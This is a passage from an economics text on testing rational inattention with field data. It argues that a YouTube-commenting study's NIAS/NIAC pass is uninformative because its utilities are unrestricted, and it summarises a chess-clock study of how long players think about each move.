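Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, applied the test to a much larger and less controlled dataset, the comments on 140,000 videos. The data included each video's title, thumbnail, and number of views, comments, likes and dislikes. They treated the view count, a measure of popularity, as the state, and the amount and tone of the commenting as the action. They grouped the videos either by category or with a neural network that put similar titles and thumbnails together, then split each group into several decision problems.

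This requires the strong assumption that each group of about 3,500 viewers behaves like a single decision maker who is uncertain how popular a video is and can find out with effort. Hoiles and colleagues report that most groups pass NIAS and NIAC, a result they call surprising, and that users prefer to comment on videos they think are popular.

I don't think a pass can surprise anyone here, because the utilities are free.

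The analysts let each decision problem have its own utility function, unrelated to the others, and under that assumption every possible record passes. The proof gives each problem the payoffs that we used to show that NIAS has almost no force when payoffs are unknown. With these payoffs, the expected payoff of action a at any belief p is the sum of the squared probabilities in p, minus the squared distance between p and the revealed posterior of a. The proof sets the cost of information to the average sum of squared probabilities in the posteriors it leads to. In every problem, the expected payoff from the group's own information then equals its cost, and the expected payoff from any other problem's information is at most its cost. NIAS and NIAC therefore both hold, whatever the comments were.

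The same is true of the entropy cost if every action has positive probability in every state, because, as we saw, some payoffs then fit each problem separately. To make the test informative, a researcher would have to hold utility fixed across several decision problems, as Caplin and Dean do. Hoiles and colleagues also report that their fitted model predicts commenting accurately, but that is a different kind of evidence and would have to be judged separately.

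Online chess provides cleaner field data because the clock records how long players think about each move. *A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard 2024) used millions of moves to compare the benefit of thinking longer, a better move, with the cost, less time for later moves. It estimated this cost directly instead of searching for some cost that would fit the data. Highly skilled players equalised the benefit and the cost, as the theory of rational inattention requires. Less skilled players spent too long on their moves, and players with less time on the clock departed further from the theory.
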